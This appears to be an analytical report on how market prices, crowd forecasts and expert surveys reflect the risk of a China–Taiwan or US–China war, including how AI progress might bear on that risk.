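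TSMC's American depositary receipts, which represent shares held in Taiwan, have often traded in New York at least 20% above the Taipei share price. Some analysts look at this premium as a sign of war risk, but it probably has more to do with American demand for AI shares than with Taiwan. The receipts of SK Hynix, a South Korean chipmaker, also had an unusually large premium in July 2026, according to finanzen.ch's *ADR-Aufschlag bei der SK hynix-Aktie erreicht ungewöhnliche Dimensionen* (2026). *US-Listing SK Hynix und der Vergleich mit TSMC* (2026) gives easier trading in the United States as one reason for TSMC's premium. Fear of war could widen the premium, because the receipts might still trade in New York after the Taipei exchange had closed, but a war would lower both prices because they depend on the same factories.

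The premium of TSMC's New York-listed shares over its Taipei shares fell from more than 20% in early 2026 to about 9% in December. The fall could reflect fading fear of war, but foreigners were also selling, while local investors and a government stabilisation fund supported the Taipei price. Cross-strait risk is only one of thirty inputs in Goldman Sachs's model of the premium.

Foreign ownership of TSMC has fallen to 68%, the lowest since 2005, but this isn't clear evidence that investors fear a war. TSMC makes up more than 15% of the main index of emerging-market shares, and many funds aren't allowed to hold more than 10% of their assets in one company, so some may have sold because of that limit.

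### Bonds, options and insurance

Government bonds show little sign of war risk. In May 2026, Taiwan's ten-year bonds yielded 1.6%, compared with 4.6% for American ones. If investors feared a 3% annual chance of losing half their money, they would want about 1.5 percentage points of extra yield. Low inflation and large domestic savings can hide such a premium, so the low yield doesn't prove that investors feel safe. The Taiwan dollar was also steady, at 31.6 to the US dollar, and Goldman Sachs expected it to strengthen.

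A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower's failure to pay. The annual hazard of default is roughly s/(1 − R), where s is the annual price of the insurance and R is the share of the debt that creditors would recover. Five-year insurance on Taiwan cost 1.76% a year in March 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2023). If creditors would recover 40%, that implies a hazard of 2.9% a year, or a 14% chance of default within five years. But the price had not changed for a year, even though Goldman's cross-strait index had reached a record in that time, so probably few people were trading. Taiwan might also keep paying its debts through a blockade, or default for reasons unrelated to conflict.

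Option prices can isolate the risk of very large losses. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs $100, and one-year puts at $41 and $39 cost 80 and 70 cents. Buying the $41 put and selling the $39 put costs 10 cents and pays $2 if the share ends below $39. Ignoring interest, this implies a risk-neutral chance of about 5% that the share will lose roughly 60% of its value. *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk* (2026) reviews research that separates the premium for such extreme losses from the rest of the option's price. Even after that correction, the estimate covers crashes from any cause, including the end of the AI boom.

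*Portfolio Optimization under Heavy Tails and Asymmetric Volatility* (2026) analyses extreme losses from 2015 to 2025 in thirty funds, many of them exposed to Taiwan. No war over Taiwan happened in those years, so the funds' past prices cannot show how large the losses from one would be.

The price of insuring ships against war mostly leaves out the risk of a great-power war, because standard policies end automatically if war breaks out between any two of the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. For the risks that are covered, the price gives a rough upper limit. If insuring a ship for one voyage costs 0.1% of its value, the chance of losing it is probably below one in a thousand, since the insurer also has to cover its costs. Insurance is more useful as a warning of a blockade. CSIS's *Scared Strait* argues that many of the economic effects of a Taiwan crisis would appear before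 any fighting.

### Comparison with the crowd forecasts

| Measure | Source | Date | Reading | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical Risk index, threats | *Geopolitical Risk Indices* | February 2026 | 150 | 100 on average, 1985–2019 |
| Cross-Strait Risk Index | So and colleagues | May 2026 | 100 | top of the scale |
| TSMC's New York premium | China Money Network | December 2026 | 9% | over 20% in early 2026 |
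| TSMC's price relative to expected earnings | China Money Network | December 2026 | 15.8 | three-year average of 18.5 |
| Five-year default insurance on Taiwan | Taipei Times | March 2023 | 1.76% a year | about 1.5% at the start of 2022 |

The news indices and crowd forecasts did not move together. In May 2026, when Goldman's index was at 100, Manifold users gave a 32% chance of a full-scale invasion before 2030. Metaculus users had given 30% for the same event ten months earlier.

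TSMC's share price is harder to compare with the forecasts. If investors shared the Metaculus forecast of July 2025, a 41% chance of an invasion before 2035, and expected the shares to lose 80% of their value in an invasion, the shares would trade about 33% below their value without war risk. Without that risk, they would trade at 23.5 times expected earnings, rather than the actual 15.8. If investors instead put the chance at 10%, the multiple without war risk would be 17.2. This simple calculation ignores dividends paid before a war, which would make the discount smaller, and wars after 2034, which would make it larger.

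An analyst choosing between 10% and 41% would need to know whether TSMC would be worth 17 or 23 times its earnings without the risk of war. The actual ratio moved by almost as much between May and December, probably because of AI. Prices therefore neither support nor contradict the crowd's invasion forecast. They are even less informative about direct US–China war, because TSMC's shareholders could lose most of their money in an invasion whether or not American forces fought.

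## How have the forecasts moved since 2022, and what moved them?

Forecasters seem about as worried about a direct US–China war as they were before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Metaculus forecast for such a war before 2035 fell from 22% in December 2021 to 15% in November 2025, mostly because less time remained, though it dropped to 9% in between before rising again. On Polymarket, the price of a bet that China would invade Taiwan by the end of 2026 fell by two-thirds between December 2025 and July 2026, again mostly because the deadline was closer. No AI event has clearly moved any of these forecasts.

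### Time decay

As a deadline approaches and nothing happens, a forecast should fall. Polymarket traders gave a 7% chance of an invasion by the end of 2026 in late April, when the contract had 6,006 hours left to run, or 0.685 years. By late July the price was 4%, with about 0.44 years left. The annual hazards are:

- late April: −ln(0.93)/0.685 = 0.0726/0.685 = 10.6%
- late July: −ln(0.96)/0.44 = 0.0408/0.44 = 9.3%

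So the price fell by more than 40%, while the hazard fell by about an eighth. If the hazard had stayed at 10.6%, the July price would have been 1 − e^(−0.106 × 0.44), or 4.6%. The shorter time remaining therefore accounts for about 2.4 of the three points, which leaves 0.6 for news.

Even the 0.6 may be an effect of rounding, because these prices are shown as whole percentages. A displayed 7% could be anything from 6.5% to 7.5%, which gives a hazard between 9.8% and 11.4%. The same rounding in July gives a hazard between 8.1% and 10.5%, so the two ranges overlap.

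Correcting for the interest that traders forgo, at 4% a year, lowers the hazard on any date by about 3.9 percentage points. The break-even hazards fall to 6.7% and 5.4%, but the trend hardly changes.

Benzinga (2025) reported an earlier price of 12% at the end of December, and Project Muninn's *Recent PLA Military Activity* (2026) gives 9% for 11 April. According to Polyguana, "No" cost 93 cents in late May, which implies a probability of about 7%.

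| Date | Price of an invasion by the end of 2026 | Years left | Annual hazard | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2025 | 12% | 1.00 | 13% | Chinese live-fire drills |
| 11 April 2026 | 9% | 0.72 | 13% | Iran war, US intelligence assessment |
| Late April 2026 | 7% | 0.69 | 11% | Reports that the US was short of missiles |
| Late May 2026 | 7% | 0.60 | 12% | Trump's visit to Beijing |
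| Late July 2026 | 4% | 0.44 | 9% | More Chinese coastguard patrols east of Taiwan |

If the monthly risk implied by the price had stayed at its December level, the July price would have been 5.4%. The passage of time therefore accounts for about 6.6 points of the eight-point fall. The other 1.4 points suggest that traders became slightly less worried.

Time decay only appears if people update their forecasts. Good Judgment Open, the public platform of the company that employs superforecasters, asked whether anyone would die in a confrontation between Chinese and Taiwanese forces from October 2023 to October 2024. The crowd's final forecast was still 5%, according to Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2023). It should have been close to zero, because the period was over and nobody had died, so many users had evidently stopped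 paying attention.

### From Ukraine to the end of 2024

The best long series is the Metaculus question on a US–China war before 2035. The last column of the table shows what the forecast would have been if the hazard had stayed at its December 2021 level.

| Date | Forecast | Annual hazard | Forecast if only time had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 (Beck) | 22% | 1.9% | 22% |
| 2022 (Schneider and Pradyu) | 16% | 1.4% | 21% |
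| June 2023 (Metaculus) | 17% | 1.6% | 20% |
| December 2024 (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL) | 9% | 0.9% | 17% |
| November 2025 (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL) | 15% | 1.8% | 16% |

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many commentators asked whether Taiwan would be next. Newspapers wrote more about the danger, and Caldara and Iacoviello's risk indices for China and Taiwan both peaked in March 2022, according to Econbrowser's *Military Conflict and Economic Warfare, China-Taiwan* (2022). But the war forecast was lower during 2022 than it had been the previous December. Forecasters may have learned from the invasion that an autocrat might start a war most experts thought irrational, but also that such a war can go badly for him, with roughly offsetting effects on their forecasts.

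Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 prompted new Chinese drills and new forecasting questions. Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation between the national military forces* (2022) opened three days after she landed. The platform asked about lethal confrontations again at the end of 2022 and in October 2023, and both later questions resolved no. Metaculus users had also been too worried about a small clash. In December 2021 they gave a 21% chance of a deadly clash between China and Taiwan before 2024, or about 11% a year, and none happened.

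The most alarming public statements came in early 2023. The United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that February. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024) collects the warnings of those years. General Mike Minihan wrote in a leaked memo that he expected war with China in 2025, citing his "gut". Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, warned of an invasion of Taiwan within two years, as he had in 2021. Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, thought an invasion within ten years was more likely than not.

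The Metaculus forecast was 17% in June 2023, at most slightly higher than in 2022. Von Sydow reports that international relations experts surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 10–19% that China would use any force against Taiwan within a year, and that only 22 respondents expected it to. He concludes that people had become more worried mainly because China's military was catching up with America's, and much less because they agreed that China meant to attack.

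By December 2024 the hazard had fallen to half its December 2021 level. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had met in California in November 2023, Taiwan had elected a president Beijing dislikes, and China had twice held large exercises around the island without anyone being killed. Any of these may have reassured forecasters, but we can't tell which because the readings are eighteen months apart.

The forecast for a smaller conflict also fell. Metaculus users had given a 53% chance of at least 100 deaths in US–China fighting before 2050, according to a comment on Schneider and Pradyu's essay. By January 2025 the forecast was 44.5%. If the first figure dates from mid-2022, the shorter time left before 2050 explains about three points of the fall.

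### The rise of 2025

Between December 2024 and November 2025 the forecast hazard of a US–China war nearly doubled, the largest move in the series. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, tariffs between the two countries passed 100% in April, and China held another large military exercise around Taiwan the same month. In November China and Japan began a dispute after Japan's prime minister said a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival.

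The people forecasting may also have changed. The number of forecasters rose from 433 to 575, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight. If the 142 newcomers were the most recent to forecast, they held about 96% of the total weight in November. In December 2024 the middle half of forecasts already ran from 5% to 20%, so newcomers with ordinary views could easily have produced a median of 15%, even if none of the older users changed their minds.

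The forecast chance of an invasion before 2035 rose from 34% in January 2025 to 41% in July. The chance of one before 2028 then fell on Metaculus from 20% in July to 10% in November, when 886 people had forecast. Part of this drop was due to time passing without an invasion. The July figure included a 5% chance of an invasion in the rest of 2025, and without one the forecast should have fallen to about 16%. The other six points must come from news or from a change in who was forecasting.

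Traders also came to see a blockade as less likely that autumn. Polymarket's price for a blockade by the end of June 2026 peaked at 24% on 18 October, then fell to 17% in late November and 10% on 30 December, according to Benzinga. The implied hazard rate dropped from 39% to 21% a year, so the price fell mostly because traders saw less risk, not because less time remained. The one-year trade truce between the United States and China that took effect in November may be the reason. The December drills did not reverse the fall, probably because the contract excludes drills and traders had seen several earlier exercises end peacefully.

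### The March 2026 intelligence assessment

On 18 March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published its annual threat assessment. ODNI (2026) judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification. It added that Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be extremely difficult and could well fail, especially if the United States intervened. The agencies still expected China to keep preparing for an invasion and pressing Taiwan by means short of war.

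Many readers took this as a reversal. William Burns, then director of the CIA, had said in February 2023 that Xi had told his military to be ready to invade by 2027, which is different from deciding to attack then. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, notes that the assessment contradicts a common interpretation of Burns's remark. Press accounts of the Pentagon's report of late 2025 differ on the same point. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) says the report projected that Beijing wanted to take the island as early as 2027, while the Taipei Times says the Pentagon thought China was preparing to be able to win such a war by then. Only the first version conflicts with the ODNI's judgement.

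Critics thought the agencies were too relaxed. China specialists quoted by The Washington Times (2026) called the assessment faulty. An article from the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, points out that the published analysis covers only an invasion, though China has other ways to use force. It also points out that China's amphibious forces are growing quickly.

Forecasters barely reacted to the assessment. Polymarket's invasion contract implied a hazard of 13% a year in December and again in April, three weeks after the assessment. On Manifold, a play-money market, the probability of a full-scale invasion before 2030 was 33% in November, 32% on 7 March, 35% on 19 April and 32% on 9 May.

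A small reaction was reasonable. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 15%. She thinks the agencies would publish such a judgement 95% of the time if no invasion were coming, and 70% of the time if one were, because Xi might decide late or hide his plans. Her new probability is

0.15 × 0.70 / (0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × 0.95) = 11.5%

If she had already heard much the same from officials, she should change her forecast less. The war with Iran had also begun less than three weeks earlier, and if it made an invasion seem more likely, the two effects could have offset each other.

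Purges in China's high command gave a separate reason to expect delay. ICDS (2026), an Estonian defence think tank, thought an attack unlikely while only Xi and one general were left on the commission that runs the armed forces. It also considered a more worrying possibility, that Xi may have removed his top general, Zhang Youxia, because Zhang thought an early attack was infeasible.

### The Iran war and the Trump–Xi meetings

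The war with Iran used up American missiles that would be needed in a war over Taiwan. On 26 April, Miller (2026) wrote in *U.S. Military Engagement* that stocks of some air-defence and precision missiles had fallen by nearly 90%, a figure that may be exaggerated. Polymarket's price for an invasion of Taiwan by the end of June rose from 2% to 2.5% in a day. Two days later it was back at 2%, according to Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?*.

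A two-month contract is a poor test of this effect, because China would need longer than that to assemble an invasion fleet, and missile stocks take years to rebuild. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 7, 2026* was still discussing delayed deliveries of Tomahawk missiles to Japan. If forecasters thought the shortage mattered, they should have raised their estimate of the chance of an invasion before 2030, but the Manifold price was the same in May as in the war's first week.

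The war also delayed Trump's visit to Beijing from March to May. He came back sounding cooler towards Taiwan, and said that a large arms purchase might have to wait. This could make an invasion more likely if Xi concludes that the United States would stay out, or less likely if he hopes to get what he wants through Trump. Polymarket's price was 7% both before and after the visit. Because less time remained before the market's deadline, the implied hazard rose slightly, from 11% to 12% a year, which is well within the margin of error.

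Analysts at Continuum Economics, a research firm, explain why they changed their forecasts. They had cut their estimate of the chance of an invasion in 2027 from 20% to 10% because of the Trump administration's stance. After the Beijing visit, the firm's note *Taiwan* put the chance of an invasion or full blockade at 5–10%. Chinese coastguard ships then began to radio merchant vessels to ask which Taiwanese port they were heading for. In response, the analysts raised the chance of a full "quarantine", in which the coastguard inspects and seizes ships, from 10–15% to 20%. They kept the chance of an invasion at 5–10% because they saw a quarantine as a substitute for one. The firm's two notes are unclear about whether that 5–10% covers 2027 alone or both 2027 and 2028, which changes the annual rate by about a factor of two.

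Xi visited Washington in September. *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (Holland and Brunnstrom, 2026) described a meeting with more personal diplomacy than public breakthroughs. The two leaders extended the trade truce to 10 January 2027, and neither government's summary mentioned Taiwan, according to *The Limits of Trump and Xi’s Photo-Op Summit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). Xi wanted an explicit statement against Taiwanese independence, which Trump did not give, but a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan remained pending.

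By the day of the summit, good news could barely have lowered the price of the 2026 contract. If the daily risk had been the same as in July, the contract would have been priced at about 2.5%, and a meeting that halved the risk for the rest of the year would have lowered that by little more than one percentage point.

### Why surveys rose while short-term prices fell

In the Atlantic Council's surveys, the share of strategists who agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years rose from 50% in 2023 to 70% in late 2025. Polymarket's price fell throughout the first half of 2026. These trends are compatible, partly because the latest survey ended before the price fell.

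The survey's ten-year window moves forward every year, so its estimates don't fall just because time passes. At a constant hazard of 5% a year, the chance of an attack within ten years stays at 39%. A contract that expires at the end of 2026 would fall from about 5% at the start of that year to 2.5% by July.

A forecast that always covers the next ten years can rise without any news. Suppose strategists believe the risk of an attack is 2% a year until the end of 2033 and 6% a year after that, perhaps because China aims to complete its military modernisation by 2035. At the end of 2023, they would put the chance of an attack in the next ten years at 18%. At the end of 2025, they would put it at 25%, because two of the more dangerous years would have replaced two of the safer ones.

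News can also widen the gap between short-term and long-term forecasts. An army undergoing a purge is less likely to attack this year, but its new commanders may be more obedient and better prepared in 2032. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave a 0.4% chance of an invasion before the end of the year, a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade before 2030, and a 70% chance of one before 2035.

In late April 2026, Polymarket traders gave 8% to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2026 and 12% to one by the end of 2027, according to The Sharp Take. Those prices imply an annualized risk of 12% for the rest of 2026 and only 4% for 2027. Few China specialists would expect the risk to fall by two-thirds at New Year, especially with a Taiwanese election due in January 2028. More likely, traders overpaid for the 2026 contract or neglected the 2027 one.

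The respondents also have different incentives, since the strategists lose nothing by being wrong, while Polymarket's traders can profit within weeks from calming news. Forecasters of the same kind also disagree with each other by much more than most of the forecasts have moved over time. Sentinel's forecasters put the chance that China tries to invade by 2030 at 43%, with individual answers from 20% to 70%, according to a comment on Manifold's invasion market.

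### Did any AI event move a war forecast?

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and some analysts feared that this would give Beijing a reason to seize Taiwan's chip factories or to stop fearing their loss. The Metaculus forecast of a US–China war barely changed between 2022 and June 2023, so any effect the controls had on it was too small to see.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model in January 2025 that nearly matched the best American ones, and AI stocks fell sharply. The war forecast rose over the following months, but DeepSeek's effect on it, if any, can't be separated from the effects of other events that year. Tariffs and Trump's return are more obvious causes.

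The jump in AI hacking ability is a better test because we have market prices from shortly before and after it. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at breaking into computer systems. Manifold's price for an invasion before 2030 was back at its March level by early May, and Polymarket's price fell slightly during April. These prices show no clear effect from the jump, although the Iran war and the intelligence assessment may also have affected them.

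Metaculus users also left AI off their list of what mattered most for an invasion. In November 2025 the list was China's new landing barges, Xi's re-election as party leader and Taiwan's domestic politics. Continuum Economics did include AI in its forecast, but thought it lowered the risk. Its analysts expected technology executives to warn Trump that losing Taiwan's chips could end American leadership in AI, and thought this warning would make him less willing to abandon the island.

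The record rules out a large and lasting reaction to the hacking news, but not a modest one. If an AI breakthrough raised the hazard of a US–China war by a tenth, the Metaculus forecast would rise only from 15% to 16.4%, and Manifold's invasion price from 32% to about 35%, where it stood for a time in April. A doubling of the hazard would be hard to miss, since it would take the Metaculus forecast to 28% and Manifold's price to 54%.

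On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A government that feared losing its secret communications, or expected to read its rival's, might have a new reason to act early. It is too soon for the forecasts to reflect the news, and we will learn almost nothing from the contracts that expire this month, because with 26 days left, doubling July's hazard rate would add only about 0.7 percentage points to the price of a contract on an invasion.

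## What do forecasters expect if AI advances quickly?

Few forecasts connect AI progress to war, and none isolates how much AI adds to the risk. The closest is from Metaculus, where users in November 2025 gave an 8% chance of a third world war by five years after AGI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, has better evidence on how the speed of progress matters. Its experts thought AI was five times as likely to cause mass deaths this century if progress by 2030 is rapid as if it is slow, but they were not forecasting war.

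### Metaculus's questions about the world after AGI

In July 2024 Metaculus held a "focus week" on what the world will look like five years after AGI. The announcement, *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, includes the assumption that humans are not extinct by then, so forecasters were meant to leave out any future in which AI or a war had killed everyone. The person who wrote it, then a Metaculus employee, put the chance of doom at about 60%. For someone with that view, the questions cover only the remaining 40%, so an 8% chance of a world war in those futures adds only about three percentage points to the overall chance of one.

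Thirty-seven people had answered the Metaculus question about a world war by December 2024. Their median forecast was 10%, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 3% to 20%. The mean a month earlier was 13.5%, so a few people thought a world war much more likely than the median forecaster did. By 9 November 2025 the median had fallen to 8%, according to the list of related questions beside Aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024).

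Some of that fall reflects there being less time left for a war to start before AGI. If forecasters expected AGI at the start of 2031, eleven months without a world war should have lowered 10% to about 9%. Still, it is odd that the forecast fell at all, because the forecast for a US–China war before 2035 rose from 9% to 15% over the same eleven months. Probably few of the people who answered the AGI question went back to update their forecasts.

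In late October 2025, 34 forecasters gave a 30% chance of "yes" on another question in the series, Aldred's *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (2024). Nuclear deterrence depends on a country being able to strike back after its enemy has struck first. Advanced AI could weaken that ability by making submarines and mobile launchers easier to find, or by making missile defences good enough to stop the few missiles that survive.

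If both forecasts are right, most futures in which deterrence fails have no world war. The chance of one in those futures would be 27% (8/30) if world wars happened only there, and lower otherwise. This is plausible, because one country might be so far ahead that the others give in without fighting, or governments might doubt that their new advantage is real and decide not to test it. But different small groups of forecasters answered the two questions.

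Fifty-nine users also forecast whether an AI company would be a military power by then, and together they put the chance at 6%. So they mostly expect governments to do any fighting, as in the usual definitions of great-power war.

### Why 8% cannot be compared with the ordinary war forecast

Suppose the 8% refers only to the five years after AGI. The annual hazard is then

−ln(0.92)/5 = 0.0834/5 = 1.7%

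The ordinary Metaculus forecast, a 15% chance of a US–China war before 2035, implies 1.8% a year. This matches the rate forecasters give for a world with fast AI progress only by coincidence, so the match doesn't show that they think AGI makes no difference to the risk of war.

The first problem is the period, because "Will there have been a World War III?" most naturally covers any world war up to the fifth anniversary of AGI, including one that starts before AGI arrives. Aldred's two questions close on 1 January 2036, which fits AGI at the start of 2031. That is about ten years from November 2025, so the hazard falls to an average of 0.8% a year. The hazard could still increase after AGI, since 0.5% a year before it and nearly 1.2% a year afterwards would also produce a total of 8%.

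The events also differ. Metaculus usually requires at least ten million deaths for a world war, while 1,000 battle deaths are enough for the US–China question. At 1.8% a year, the chance of a US–China war by the start of 2036 is between 16% and 17%. For those wars to account for the whole 8%, about half of them would have to kill at least ten million people, which is a pessimistic assumption. A war between Russia and NATO could make up part of the 8%, or the forecasters may expect the years around AGI to be unusually dangerous.

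A better design would be to ask one group of people how likely a single event is between fixed dates, both if AI progress is fast and if it is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this for catastrophes.

### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for probabilities. Earlier survey waves covered subjects such as robotics, the economy, and security and geopolitics. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

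Respondents considered two scenarios for the state of AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, which goes beyond most definitions of AGI. A catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity, now over 800 million people, dies within five years. World War II killed about 3% of the world's population, so a US–China war could be the deadliest in history and still fall far short of this threshold. Among wars, probably only a large nuclear war or one fought with engineered diseases would meet it.

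The table shows the median expert's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe. The forecasts in the middle column, which are not conditional on AI progress, come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI-related catastrophe by the end of | Slow progress | No condition | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
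| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Each unconditional forecast lies between the two conditional ones, so these numbers are coherent, unlike the Metaculus pairs about cruise missiles and the defence of Taiwan. If progress could only be slow or rapid, the forecasts for 2050 would imply a 25% chance of rapid progress, since 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. This estimate is rough because the forecasts are medians.

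The 25% chance of rapid progress may be too low. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that good forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and it did. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 75% likely, but otherwise agrees with the experts, would put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 4% instead of 2%.

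The median expert expects the decades around the arrival of very capable AI to be more dangerous than those that follow. With rapid AI progress, the forecast risk is about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about 0.1% a year for the rest of the century.

### Where war would appear in these forecasts

LEAP also asked about a catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put its probability by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for one directly caused by AI. Metaculus also forecasts a 15% chance of a US–China war before 2035, but LEAP's figure is for a far deadlier event over a much longer period, and works out at only 0.2% a year.

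If a government started a nuclear war because its rival was about to build AGI, AI would be the reason for the war but not its direct cause in the ordinary sense. A respondent who reasoned this way would count the war under "any cause" but not in the AI figure, so it would be part of the difference between the two figures.

The gap between the experts' estimates of the total risk and the risk from AI stays at about five percentage points regardless of the speed of AI progress. If progress is rapid, the estimates are 15% for any cause and 10% for AI. With no condition on speed, they are 10% and 5%. If progress is slow, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, so an AI risk of 2% implies a total of nearly 7%. If the experts had expected rapid AI progress to make nuclear war much more likely through fear and rivalry, the gap should have been wider in the rapid scenario.

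This is weak evidence, partly because subtracting one median from another can mislead. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as AI-related. Some wrote that AI was becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. They may have counted a war over AGI as an AI catastrophe, in which case the rise from 2% to 10% includes the added risk of war.

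The experts put a 62% chance on AI causing a smaller disaster by 2050, defined as an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters put the chance at 70%. Both groups most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

The institute now also collects forecasts from four leading AI models. In September 2026 their median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was 8.5%, about twice the experts' 4.2%. The institute also had each model forecast on the assumption that the best AI system's score six months later would be at the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast. Under this assumption, the forecast for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. The human experts' forecast for 2030 was more than twelve times as high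 with rapid progress as with slow progress, but rapid progress is a much stronger condition than a 75th-percentile score after six months.

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark, so these forecasts deserve some attention, but they are probably less reliable on a subject like this. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many respondents in an earlier LEAP wave thought AI did well on questions with plenty of data but struggled with geopolitics. Alexander adds that when the institute tested this about a year ago, AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

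### What security practitioners expect

People who work in national security are more inclined to link AI to conflict with China. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 87% of whom had worked for the US government. When asked how AI would affect the risk of escalation between the United States and China, 54% said it would increase the risk, 7% said it would reduce it, and 27% were uncertain. Most of the rest thought it would depend on factors such as how the two countries use AI and which is ahead.

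On a second question, about how AI would reshape conflict, only 23% of respondents chose new great-power conflict. Nearly a third were unsure, 19% expected more frequent regional wars and 15% expected no significant change. These answers are compatible with the 54%, because AI could double a small risk of war and still leave peace much more likely. They don't seem to reflect doubts about AI itself, since 80% of respondents expected AGI-like systems by 2035.

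These figures, like those from the surveys of China specialists, are shares of respondents and can't be converted into a probability of war. The survey did ask how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people before 2050. The most common answers were between 1% and 5%, and about a quarter of respondents said 10% or more. The survey was supported by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. People who were already worried may have been more willing to take part.

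The respondents' main military concern was that AI would speed up operations until human commanders lost control. On nuclear weapons, they feared an accident more than a deliberate attack.

### The 2022 forecasts about nuclear command

The study by Wehsener and colleagues was an early attempt to forecast that second danger. In September 2022, Metaculus's selected forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would make a neural network an essential part of its nuclear command and control systems before 2028, and a 15% chance that China would. Uses such as helping to choose targets, plan a missile's path or filter noise from signals counted, but war games did not.

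The question also required credible public evidence by 2038, and this requirement had a large effect. One forecaster thought the United States had a 60% chance of adopting such a network and that the public would then have a 35% chance of learning about it. For China the same forecaster gave 70% and 15%:

- United States: 0.60 × 0.35 = 21%
- China: 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%

This forecaster thought China more likely to put AI in its nuclear systems, yet gave China half the probability of a "yes". Anyone who reads the published 20% and 15% as the two countries' chances of adopting the technology will greatly underestimate how likely at least some of the forecasters thought adoption was.

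The forecasters thought the most likely uses of AI were filtering noise and planning trajectories, perhaps with older systems running alongside as a check. This resembles what has happened since. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner write in their foreword to the 2026 survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that policy still bars AI from nuclear launch decisions, but that AI is entering the systems for sensing, warning and decision support.

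The forecasters also estimated the chance of a deadly US–China air or sea incident, but they didn't give separate estimates with and without AI in nuclear command. Their answers therefore don't show whether adding AI to nuclear command would make war more likely.

### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal effect

A forecast of war under fast and slow AI progress would have the same weakness as the Metaculus pair about cruise missiles, because something else could cause both the progress and the war. Suppose relations between the United States and China are equally likely to be hostile or calm over the next decade. If they are hostile, both governments spend heavily on AI, and rapid progress has a 60% chance, compared with 20% if they are calm. Suppose also that war has a 24% chance under hostile relations and 6% under calm ones, whatever happens in AI.

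Three-quarters of the futures with rapid progress then have hostile relations, compared with one-third of the others:

- war given rapid progress: 0.75 × 24% + 0.25 × 6% = 19.5%
- war without rapid progress: 0.33 × 24% + 0.67 × 6% = 12%

A well-calibrated forecaster would report a gap of 7.5 percentage points, although in this example AI has no effect on war at all.

War can also affect AI progress. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a war over Taiwan before 2035, again whatever happens in AI. Without a war, AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by then. With one, the loss of Taiwan's chip factories cuts this to 30%. The chance of war is then 6% in futures where AGI arrives by 2035 and 38% in futures where it doesn't. A reader could mistake this difference for evidence that AGI prevents war, when it arises only because war delays AGI.

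These two errors work in opposite directions, and real forecasts probably contain both, so it is hard to tell whether a conditional forecast exaggerates or understates AI's effect. The LEAP figures have a mild form of the second error. A catastrophe in 2028 that killed 800 million people would probably stop AI from reaching the rapid scenario by 2030, so the estimate of 1% by 2030 leaves out most early catastrophes.

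A war during the transition might also have nothing to do with AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes most AI forecasts for assuming that a conflict over Taiwan would be largely about AI. Its author sees a decent chance that one starts before either side takes AGI seriously, and cites China's new landing barges and its amphibious exercises with civilian ferries. The argument is reasonable for the next few years, but it is less persuasive the sooner AGI arrives, and also because the US and China are already in a dispute over access to AI chips.

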